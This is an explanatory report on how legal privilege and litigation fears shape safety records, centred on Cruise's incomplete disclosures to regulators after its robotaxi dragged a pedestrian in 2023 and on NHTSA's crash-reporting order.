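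Companies occasionally persuade a court to keep safety reviews confidential. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which a court shielded consultants' safety reports. But the plaintiffs were employees alleging age discrimination, and the problems discussed in the reports had not hurt anyone. A robotaxi company would be unwise to rely on that case against an injured cyclist. Congress has given accident investigators stronger protection by barring their board's reports from civil damages suits, but that protection does not extend to a company's own engineers.

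### Keeping evidence that already exists

Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, including by switching off automatic message deletion. For the San Francisco collision, that duty probably begins when the ambulance arrives. If a company loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to make up for the loss. The judge can impose the harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the company, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of it.

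The duty to preserve evidence covers only records that exist and does not oblige anyone to write an analysis. A company whose chat system deletes everything after 30 days could lawfully have lost the March discussion by June, if nothing in March gave it reason to expect a lawsuit. California's requirement to store crash sensor data for three years would not have preserved that discussion. The company could lose the case if it deleted the engineer's message after the collision, but a telephone call would have left no record to preserve.

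### What data-breach lawyers learned from Capital One

The best evidence on how these rules change behavior comes from data breaches, and much of it concerns a single ruling. In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that an intruder had taken the personal data of about 100 million people. It hired a law firm the next day, and the bank and the firm then hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report explained how the intruder got in, which controls had failed and what to fix.

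Capital One's customers sued, and a magistrate judge ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's incident response report. The district judge upheld the order on June 25, 2020, according to the National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020). The bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without the prospect of a lawsuit. It already had a contract with Mandiant for nearly identical work and first paid the firm from a budget for "business critical" expenses. It also sent the report to auditors, regulators and many employees outside the legal department, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020).

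Sensible precautions can therefore count against a company. JD Supra's *Capital One Court Sends Mixed Signals* observes that the bank was hurt by hiring an investigator in advance, though this was sensible planning, and by giving the findings to people who could use them. By contrast, the credit bureau Experian kept its own Mandiant report confidential in 2017, after sending it to outside lawyers first and giving its response team only a redacted version.

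*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examined how lawyers adapted, using 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and that at least 75% did not after it. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases.

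When investigators do write a report, lawyers edit it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs." The same lawyer objected to written recommendations because a client might carry out only three of nine, then suffer a second breach that one of the other six would have prevented. Lawyers were also more willing to ask for a report when the client's security had been good. The written record therefore covers too few breaches and probably overrepresents companies that had good security.

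Several investigators said that their advice suffered as a result. One pointed out that nobody on a telephone call can read out 7,000 internet addresses to block. Technical staff had no document to show their managers when asking for money, and some had to leave calls once they had told the lawyers what they knew. Many lawyers replied that oral briefings were good enough, though a few disagreed.

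Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they were paying for much of the work. One regulatory official had mostly stopped asking for reports because companies rarely had them written, while a state insurance regulator usually got its information because it could threaten a company's license.

The study explains these practices better than it measures how common they are, as its authors acknowledge. They found many participants through insurers' lists of approved law firms and through recommendations. They did not record the interviews because participants were uncomfortable with it, but they checked their summary with the participants afterwards. Some lawyers also benefit from exaggerating the value of secrecy, which helps them keep control of the work. However, the lawyers gave accounts that do not flatter them, and the investigators, whose interests differ, said much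 the same.

### How far this applies to vehicles

Robotaxi companies should leave a more complete record of an incident than companies that suffer data breaches. After a breach, a cyber insurance hotline often connects the company directly to a law firm. Schwarcz and colleagues note that companies usually call lawyers later after other kinds of incident. A robotaxi company also employs its own engineers and collects its own logs, so part of the analysis may exist before any lawyer is involved. It must report to NHTSA within days of a serious crash, and to a state DMV that can take away its permit, much as the insurance regulator could threaten a license.

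Most data breaches never lead to a lawsuit, yet lawyers still kept findings out of writing. Someone with a broken collarbone and a video of the crash is much more likely to sue, which gives lawyers more reason to do the same after a crash. The San Diego jail shows that lawyers can also run incident reviews in fields far from cybersecurity. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company hired an outside law firm to investigate and published the firm's report.

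The effect on vehicle records is therefore probably strongest for written explanations and recommendations, and weakest for sensor data and the basic facts that regulators demand. This is an inference from another industry, and interviews with robotaxi engineers and their lawyers could easily change it.

### The case for privilege

Defenders of privilege argue that a company will tell its lawyer the truth only if the conversation stays private, and that a lawyer who doesn't know the truth gives bad advice. Crowell & Moring's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) quotes the FirstEnergy court's holding that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts." In *Greer*, Judge Graber recalled advising employers after industrial accidents, which meant establishing the facts and sometimes recommending new policies. A lawyer who tells a robotaxi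 company to keep its cars from turning right across bike lanes until it has fixed the software may prevent more injuries than a public report would.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the company would have done the same analysis without privilege. If so, privilege hides useful information without improving safety. Security work done before a breach offers a partial test, because courts rarely protect it. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought companies carried out security checks regardless, although lawyers sometimes toned down the results. This fits the view in *Dowling* that companies would continue routine reviews without protection.

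In investigations after an incident, however, lawyers had less put in writing when the Capital One ruling made protection less certain, as defenders of privilege would predict. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose stronger confidentiality for work done in response to a breach, whether or not a lawyer is involved, combined with a duty to disclose specified forensic evidence. Abolishing privilege without other changes could lead a robotaxi company to discuss its findings by telephone instead of writing confidential reports.

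### Protective orders and confidential settlements

Documents that privilege doesn't cover can stay out of public view too. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds good cause can issue a protective order limiting who may read material exchanged in discovery. Companies commonly ask for one to protect trade secrets, and plaintiffs' lawyers often agree because it gets them the documents sooner. An injured cyclist's lawyers might learn why the software failed and be forbidden to tell another injured cyclist, or even their own client if the order is for "attorneys' eyes only."

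A settlement can make that secrecy permanent. The injured person accepts money and promises not to discuss the case, and the lawyers return or destroy the documents. The agreement cannot stop a regulator from demanding the same files or another plaintiff from seeking them in discovery. But that plaintiff has to start again, and may not know that a 12-page analysis exists.

*Greer* shows that privilege can put a record out of reach even after the other side has obtained it. The injured man's lawyers got the jail reports under an attorneys'-eyes-only order and filed parts of them under seal. About two weeks after the case settled, three news organizations asked the judge to unseal the reports, hoping to explain the high rate of deaths in the county's jails. The judge agreed, but the Ninth Circuit found the reports privileged and ordered the lawyers for the plaintiff and the press to return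 or destroy their copies.

Protective orders do less harm inside a company than privilege can. An engineer who expects one can write a full analysis and send it to the whole team, because the public probably won't see it. But the order lasts only as long as the judge maintains it, and evidence shown to a jury usually becomes public, as some of Tesla's internal documents have. A company with a damaging analysis in its files therefore has a strong reason to settle before trial.

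## What Cruise told regulators after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal messages about a crash unless a lawsuit reaches trial. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, is the best-documented exception. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what it had told regulators about a collision three weeks earlier. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) made the firm's report public by filing it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), although it was still marked as attorney-client privileged.

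### The collision and the 20-foot drag

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco against the signal. She walked through the lane of a Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the woman and that a human driver probably couldn't have either.

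Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the car used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the car's side. It therefore treated the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from registering this.

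The car stopped after about 20 feet because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others. It never recognized that a person was underneath. Without the wheel problem, it could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have realized the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

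The Nissan's role therefore cleared Cruise of blame for the first impact, but the dragging showed a serious fault in its software. Over the next day, Cruise told almost everyone about the Nissan but did not volunteer information about the dragging to anyone outside the company.

### What Cruise knew by breakfast

Within minutes of the collision, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the robotaxi dragging her. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the city's fire department had not mentioned a second car. More than 200 employees joined Cruise's emergency chat channel and video call at some point, and the discussion soon turned almost entirely to correcting the press. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege." Shortly after midnight, the communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that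 the robotaxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, which they did not yet know was false.

A contractor at the scene had already seen signs of the dragging, including blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car ended up. The contractor took more than 100 photos and videos, and was then told to bring the phone to Cruise's offices instead of uploading them to the usual chat channel. The contractor believed the instruction was meant to protect the woman's privacy, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but Quinn Emanuel could not establish who had looked at the pictures.

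At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the emergency channel that the car had moved after the collision. Wood had worked this out from technical data sent to the company's remote assistance center. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and Wood replied, "I believe so." The channel had 77 members at the time. A full video from nine cameras, lasting 45 seconds, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28.

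By then more than 100 people were in a crisis meeting where staff discussed the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and decided not to correct what Cruise had told reporters. An employee described the leaders as leaning toward "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner." Cruise kept showing reporters a clip that ended at impact, and it repeated the "complete stop" statement well into the afternoon. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published that statement.

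Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman, as a city politician had said. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the allegation on October 6, which was apparently the first time it was reported publicly. Cruise didn't drop the "complete stop" line until October 13, after a communications employee checked it with a Cruise lawyer, who replied, "I don't think we can say this."

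### The plan to let the video speak for itself

Cruise treated regulators differently from the press. Its staff would follow the company's usual practice of summarizing the crash, playing the full video and waiting for questions, which employees described as letting the video speak for itself. This left regulators to spot the most important fact, that the car had dragged the pedestrian, on their own in footage that some of them found hard to watch.

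During the night, Cruise's head of government affairs wanted to open the briefings with a short clip of the Nissan's impact before showing the wider scene. Colleagues argued for showing more, and the team preparing for NHTSA chose the full video because it did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball." At that team's preparation meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly." The team agreed that if NHTSA asked about the dragging, it would mainly say that Cruise was still investigating.

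NHTSA officials didn't ask about the dragging. Wood was playing the video from a home computer with a poor internet connection, and it kept freezing or going blank. During one showing, Wood paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise then described the part the officials had missed. By some accounts, Wood also said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Wood was probably talking about the rescue, but Cruise lawyers later worried that NHTSA had taken the remark to mean that the car had stayed still.

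Cruise met with the DMV an hour later, and the two sides disagree about how much of the video it showed. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who remembered said Wood had played the full video, again with connection problems, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer did not settle the question. Nobody claims that Cruise told the DMV that its car had dragged a woman. According to secondhand accounts, an employee who attended the meeting said afterwards that Cruise was "kind of lucky they didn't ask."

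That afternoon Cruise met officials from San Francisco's transportation agency, police and fire department. Cruise's government affairs leaders had been reluctant to show video to the transportation agency, which they saw as an adversary that might leak it. This time the video played properly. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the footage, perhaps half a dozen times. When officials asked whether the woman was under the car as it moved, Cruise's staff said yes. One Cruise employee, also seeing the full video for the first time, described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning."

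The city meeting is good evidence that Cruise's staff would answer a direct question truthfully, even from officials they distrusted. It also makes their earlier silence harder to excuse, because people who had a clear view of the video noticed the movement at once. When NHTSA and the DMV asked nothing about the movement, Cruise's staff should have suspected that those officials had not seen it.

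Cruise did not call NHTSA or the DMV back to explain. It sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. that day, but the DMV did not receive a copy until October 13, and only after requesting footage in writing. Cruise first showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation that left out the camera angles showing the impact and the dragging most clearly. By then the DMV had learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. On October 19 Cruise told the CPUC in writing that the car had tried to pull out of its lane, but did not mention that the woman was underneath, although the enclosed video showed this.

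### Three written reports to NHTSA

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order as it then stood, Cruise had to report the crash within one day, file an updated report on the tenth day, and update it again if it learned anything important. The form required a written description of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details," which included the robotaxi dragging the pedestrian 20 feet.

Cruise had a paralegal who did not know about the dragging write the report. At 11:30 a.m. on October 3, the paralegal sent a draft to another lawyer and to the deputy general counsel and the communications director, who both had to approve it under company policy. The draft said that the Nissan had launched the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi, and the final version said "deflecting" instead. Another edit stressed that she had passed "completely" through the robotaxi's lane before the Nissan hit her, and a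 third removed a line saying that the collision had not damaged the car. Nobody raised the dragging, although the deputy general counsel had called it the biggest issue that morning. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., 57 minutes after sending NHTSA the full video.

Cruise seems unlikely to have been hiding the dragging from NHTSA, since it sent the agency the video before the narrative. NHTSA had requested the footage as confidential business information, so it would probably stay inside the agency. But the public might read the narrative in NHTSA's spreadsheet. Anyone relying on it would have learned that another car had thrown a woman in front of a robotaxi, but nothing about what the robotaxi did to her after the impact.

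Some Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the narrative should cover only the collision. Quinn Emanuel disagreed, as did the employee who had set up the company's reporting system, who was on vacation that week. After the DMV's suspension, Cruise staff asked why the report had left out the second movement, and a company lawyer drafted a reply that Cruise never used. The lawyer wrote that the report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video in a meeting. On the day of that meeting, the same lawyer had told a colleague that the video cut out before the car moved again.

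The second report, which Quinn Emanuel dates to October 10 and NHTSA to October 11, repeated the first narrative and added that there were no updates, although Forbes had published the dragging allegation several days earlier. The paralegal had asked three colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One of them answered, "Unfortunately no," referring to the woman's medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news about the incident either, found nothing new in the incident database and filed the report. Cruise's procedures required a lawyer to approve changes to the narrative, but no approval was needed to leave it unchanged.

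The third report, filed on November 3, did mention the dragging. GM had pressed for this, and Cruise's chief legal officer, who had not reviewed the first two reports, told staff that the filing should be "complete and accurate." One of the company's lawyers still thought the addition unnecessary, because Cruise was about to describe the same events in a recall notice. The new sentence was still mild for an event of this kind, saying that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary."

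In California, Cruise filed only an insurance form with the DMV. It did not file the state's collision form, which required a written account of the crash, because it decided that the form applied only to cars on a testing permit and this car was operating under a deployment permit. Under that interpretation, a company could stop describing its crashes in writing once it moved from testing to carrying paying passengers.

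In April 2026, the California DMV announced expanded collision reporting, and companies must now send it their NHTSA crash reports. They must also submit a year of those reports when they first apply for a deployment permit. Some other reporting duties still vary by permit type, according to Inside Global Tech. An omission like Cruise's in the federal report would now mislead both agencies and put the company's permit at risk more directly.

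### What the crash and the omissions cost

On October 16 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which Cruise had reported, including the one on October 2. The other two had appeared only on social media, and the federal order may not have required Cruise to report them. A researcher using only the official crash data would still have missed half of the incidents behind the investigation.

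The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement at the October 3 meeting. Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision.

The financial penalties followed in 2024. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, dated September 26, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its first two reports and to accept at least two years of extra reporting and regular meetings with the agency. The CPUC fined it $112,500 over allegations that it covered up the incident, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024). In November Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge over the first report. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a $500,000 fine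 and a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. GM also settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

| Consequence | Size | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension | All driverless operation in California | The car's behavior and the October 3 briefing |
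| Recall | 950 vehicles | The software fault |
| Settlement with the injured woman | At least $8 million | Her injuries |
| CPUC penalty | $112,500 | Incomplete and misleading disclosure |
| NHTSA civil penalty | $1.5 million | The one-day and ten-day reports |
| Criminal fine | $500,000 | The one-day report |

The three penalties for poor disclosure add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the lowest figure for the settlement. GM itself had agreed to forfeit far more, $900 million, in 2015 after admitting that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers about it, according to the Justice Department. That experience may be why GM pressed Cruise to correct its report, though this is a guess.

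After the suspension, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another co-founder resigned. The company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. It never returned to driverless passenger service, and in December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise had lost billions of dollars before the crash, so GM might have closed it anyway, but losing its main market and the regulators' trust made the business much harder to justify.

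### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a fixation on correcting the press. Ten months later Cruise admitted to a charge of providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The law firm's conclusion can be reconciled with this admission, so the admission does not prove that the firm whitewashed its client.

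Most of the law firm's reasons concern the video. Cruise's staff tried to play it to several agencies, sent it to NHTSA the same day and discussed it openly with city officials, who might well have told the state. The firm thought it implausible that a company trying to conceal the dragging would do all this. This is a fairly strong argument about the briefings, and Cruise itself summarized the finding as being about what its staff said on October 3. It is a much weaker defense of the written reports, which were the subject of the criminal charge. The firm explained those reports by pointing to a badly supervised paralegal and lawyers who misunderstood the form.

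The law firm's evidence also had gaps. The firm, which was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. It learned late of two remote assistance workers whose accounts suggested they had noticed the car moving on the night of the crash. One recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps." By the time the firm learned of them, Cruise had laid off much of its workforce, and neither worker gave an interview. The firm was still reviewing documents when it issued its report.

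In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's. Readers learn that GM urged Cruise to disclose the dragging, but not who at GM did so or why. Smith also criticized the heavy redactions in Exponent's technical analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car.

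Smith's main criticism was that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The evidence for this is strong. Senior leaders knew by 7 a.m. that the car had moved again, discussed correcting the company's statement and decided not to, while their staff kept giving reporters a false account. The head of communications justified this by saying Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press." But Cruise had already given reporters a false account, so it could hardly rely on a right to stay silent. In fairness to Cruise, Smith also objected that describing the event as a driverless car dragging a pedestrian leaves out as much as Cruise's first statement did.

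The criminal admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding on the written report, because prosecutors had access to NHTSA's account, to witnesses and to some privileged documents that the public has never seen. But Cruise had good reason to admit an intent that prosecutors might have struggled to prove, since accepting the charge let it avoid a trial, a possible conviction and further damage to its relations with regulators. "Influence" is also a broad word. The Justice Department's statement does not identify any employee who had the necessary intent, and most of the facts in it are also in the law firm's report. NHTSA was even more careful, writing in its order only that it had "asserted" that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

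The most plausible reading is that the paralegal made an honest mistake, that at least one person who approved the report or could have corrected it knew what was missing, and that nobody with authority wanted to raise the omission. Whether that amounts to intent depends on what the deputy general counsel and a few others were thinking on the afternoon of October 3, which is not in the public record.

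According to NHTSA's order, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that needed further details about the incident and the automated driving system's part in it. These were low-speed crashes without severe injuries or press inquiries. Cruise therefore seems to have given little detail about what its software did even when the company was not in a crisis.

### How much fear of lawsuits explains

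There is little public evidence that fear of litigation shaped what Cruise told regulators. Quinn Emanuel's report contains two hints of it, both in footnotes. On October 12 an employee wrote that the pressure on NHTSA to investigate was "no doubt" coming from safety advocates and the "trial bar," meaning plaintiffs' lawyers. Two days earlier, when the DMV asked for more video, staff debated whether and when to provide it, "citing legal concerns." Those concerns could equally have been about a lawsuit, the pedestrian's privacy or the company's trade secrets.

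Leaving the dragging out of the narrative would also have barely changed Cruise's chance of losing in court. The injured woman's lawyers could get the nine-camera video, the photos and the car's data in discovery, and any jury would have found the video more persuasive than a sentence on a federal form. A Cruise lawyer worried about her claim would have had more reason to keep the cause of the dragging out of writing, which was that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. But Cruise published that explanation in its recall notice a month after the crash.

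Cruise's staff wrote as if no plaintiff's lawyer would ever read their messages. They discussed the dragging in a channel with dozens of members, took notes at the meetings where they planned what to tell regulators, and joked or worried in writing about what officials had missed. The data-breach lawyers described earlier would have moved most of this to the telephone. Cruise's lawyers apparently did not, and some of them pushed for more accurate statements.

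Fear of bad publicity explains what Cruise told regulators on the first day much better than the threat of litigation does. Cruise's leaders talked constantly about headlines and did not want to set off more news stories. The paralegal's misunderstanding explains the ten-day report well enough. Publicity doesn't, because Forbes had already published the allegation by then and Cruise had less left to protect.

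Cruise's permit probably mattered too. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise gave the crash briefing during that visit. Because it wanted permission to put more cars on the road, Cruise had an obvious reason to focus on the Nissan's role in the crash. Taken at face value, the criminal admission also suggests that Cruise feared a regulator, because it admitted trying to influence NHTSA's investigation.

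Fear of lawsuits could still have influenced Cruise's reports more than the documents suggest. The company asked Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, but the law firm's clients faced an injury claim and a criminal investigation, so it had little reason to look for evidence that they had worded their reports with a jury in mind. If Cruise's lawyers discussed the woman's likely claim on October 3, they probably did so in privileged messages. Cruise may have given some of those messages to prosecutors, but it has not published them.

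## What the federal crash-reporting order requires and what it leaves out

The Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021, required Cruise to describe its crash to the agency in writing. Under NHTSA's older "early warning" rules, a manufacturer had to report a death only if somebody had already made a claim or alleged a defect, according to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026). Those reports came quarterly and did not show whether a vehicle had an ADS or Level 2 system.

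The order requires companies to report crashes even if nobody complains. But they can report only the crashes they hear about, and some still depend on customers and lawyers to tell them.

### An order to 106 companies

Federal vehicle safety law (49 U.S.C. 30166) lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions." NHTSA used this power to send an order to a list of companies instead of writing a regulation for the whole industry. An order is quicker to issue than a regulation but easier to withdraw. In late 2024, Reuters reported that advisers to the incoming administration wanted to end the reporting program (cited in Consumer Reports, *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025). The administration kept a narrower version that expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation.

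NHTSA served the first version of the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list now has 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators, parts suppliers and chipmakers such as Nvidia. Companies not on the list and private car owners have no duty to report.

NHTSA's cost estimate allows two hours of company staff time for each report, including 20 minutes for a lawyer. The agency expects its own analysts to spend about 15 minutes on three-quarters of the reports, so a company's lawyer may spend longer on a typical report than the regulator does. Many of the contacts on NHTSA's list are general counsels, and Kia's is its vice president for product litigation and regulatory compliance. This is only weak evidence of who writes the reports, because lawyers commonly receive a company's legal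 papers.

### Which crashes companies must report

The order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a parked car, the robotaxi was involved if its braking contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did.

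The automated system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Without that margin, a company could leave out crashes in which the system returned control to the driver just before impact. A car traveling at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so the rule also includes some crashes in which the driver had been in control for a while. An attempt to switch the system on counts even if the system does not engage.

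Companies must report the most serious crashes within five calendar days of receiving notice. A crash qualifies if someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment, if any vehicle's air bag deploys, or if a vehicle hits a "vulnerable road user," such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the company's vehicle has an ADS, the crash also qualifies if any vehicle is towed away. An injury that paramedics treat at the roadside isn't enough by itself.

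Companies with ADS vehicles must also report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, and crashes with less damage in which the ADS vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another car lightly bumps a stationary robotaxi, the company usually doesn't have to report it.

After filing a five-day report, a company must update it if it receives materially new information for any of nine fields, including the narrative. NHTSA expects updates to only about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of ADS reports. ADS vehicles record so much data that the first report can be detailed. But if the estimate is right, companies won't update their five-day reports for about 96% of serious ADS crashes, even though engineers may need longer than five days to find the cause.

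The table compares the current rules with those of 2023 and with NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). By December 2021, NHTSA had decided to allow five days for reporting tow-away and air bag crashes (NHTSA, 2021). It made the change in the second amendment, which *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* summarizes (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

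| Event | From August 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update on the tenth day | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Air bag deployment | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away, ADS | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days | Five days |
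| Tow-away alone, Level 2 | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, except some minor ones |
| Month without crashes | "No incidents" report | "No incidents" report | No report |

The wording on vulnerable road users also became narrower. The 2021 version covered a crash that a pedestrian had allegedly caused, even if no vehicle touched the pedestrian. Since June 2025, this wording has covered a crash only if a vehicle hit the person.

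### A tow-away that no longer counts

Suppose a driver is using a Level 2 system on a highway where the lane markings split at an exit. The system follows the wrong line, and the car scrapes along a concrete barrier until a front wheel breaks. The impact is too shallow to set off the air bags, the driver is unhurt, and a truck tows the car away.

If this crash happened on June 2, 2025, and the carmaker learned of it the next day, the carmaker had to report it by June 8. Three weeks later, the carmaker would not have had to report the same crash, but a robotaxi company would still have had to report it within five days.

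If the impact had been at a slightly steeper angle, an air bag might have deployed, and the carmaker would then have had to report the crash. The software would have made the same mistake, so whether NHTSA hears about it depends partly on luck. Consumer Reports criticized the change for allowing this kind of omission and said NHTSA had done nothing about companies that already reported too few crashes.

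NHTSA replied to such criticism in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), saying that it had kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations and that "fender bender" reports were less likely to be useful. Manufacturers must still report any safety defect they identify, and drivers can complain to NHTSA directly. These are good reasons to stop collecting reports of dented bumpers, but they are less convincing when a car can't be driven away, because a crash that severe can reveal a serious software fault even if nobody is hurt.

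The change also makes a company's classification of its system more important. NHTSA found that companies had sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS and ADS as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct this. A company that wrongly treats an ADS as Level 2 now avoids reporting its tow-away crashes as well as its minor ones.

### How better monitoring makes a company look worse

Suppose two carmakers each have a million Level 2 cars on the road, and each has 200 crashes a year that meet the order's criteria. The first company's cars send it a signal after a severe impact, so it learns of 180 of them. The second company's cars send nothing, so it learns of only 30, from customers, news stories and lawyers' letters. NHTSA's spreadsheet shows six times as many crashes for the first company, although the two are equally safe. Even if the second company's cars crashed twice as often, it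 would report only about 60 crashes, a third of the first company's total.

The second company's reports would also overrepresent severe and disputed crashes, because people are more likely to hire a lawyer over a serious injury than over a sore neck. It would write many of those reports after receiving a claim, whereas the first company would usually file before the injured person had hired a lawyer. If fear of lawsuits makes narratives vaguer, the effect should therefore be strongest at the companies that monitor their cars least.

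The order requires a Level 2 carmaker to report only the crashes it learns about, and each report adds to the carmaker's public total and creates a document that plaintiffs can quote. This gives the carmaker some reason to avoid learning about crashes, as Polinsky and Shavell's model would predict.

NHTSA has weakened that incentive by defining notice broadly, so that even an unverified allegation counts, from any source and in any form. It also looks through police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. A company therefore takes a risk if it ignores a customer's letter, but the order does not require it to install equipment that would report crashes to it automatically.

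The problem hardly arises for robotaxis, because a company needs a constant stream of data to run them. Makers of Level 2 cars also have reasons to collect crash data, such as fixing their software and defending themselves in court. The order therefore probably has little effect on whether a carmaker collects telemetry at all. It could have more effect on smaller decisions, such as whether to pay for more reliable crash alerts or to search old data for crashes the alerts missed.

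NHTSA could make the totals fairer by also collecting mileage, but it declined to do so in 2026, saying the order was an early-warning tool and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. That is reasonable for finding defects, since the agency can request mileage once it opens an investigation. But NHTSA also publishes the reports, and readers who use them to rank companies may penalize the company that monitors its cars best.

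### Tesla's late reports

Telemetry improves crash reporting only if it works and someone acts on the data. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on August 19, 2025, after identifying numerous reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

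On September 25, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists 123 potentially late reports. The agency asked about database outages, interruptions in data from cars, and faulty communication modules in the cars. It also asked how Tesla had learned of each crash.

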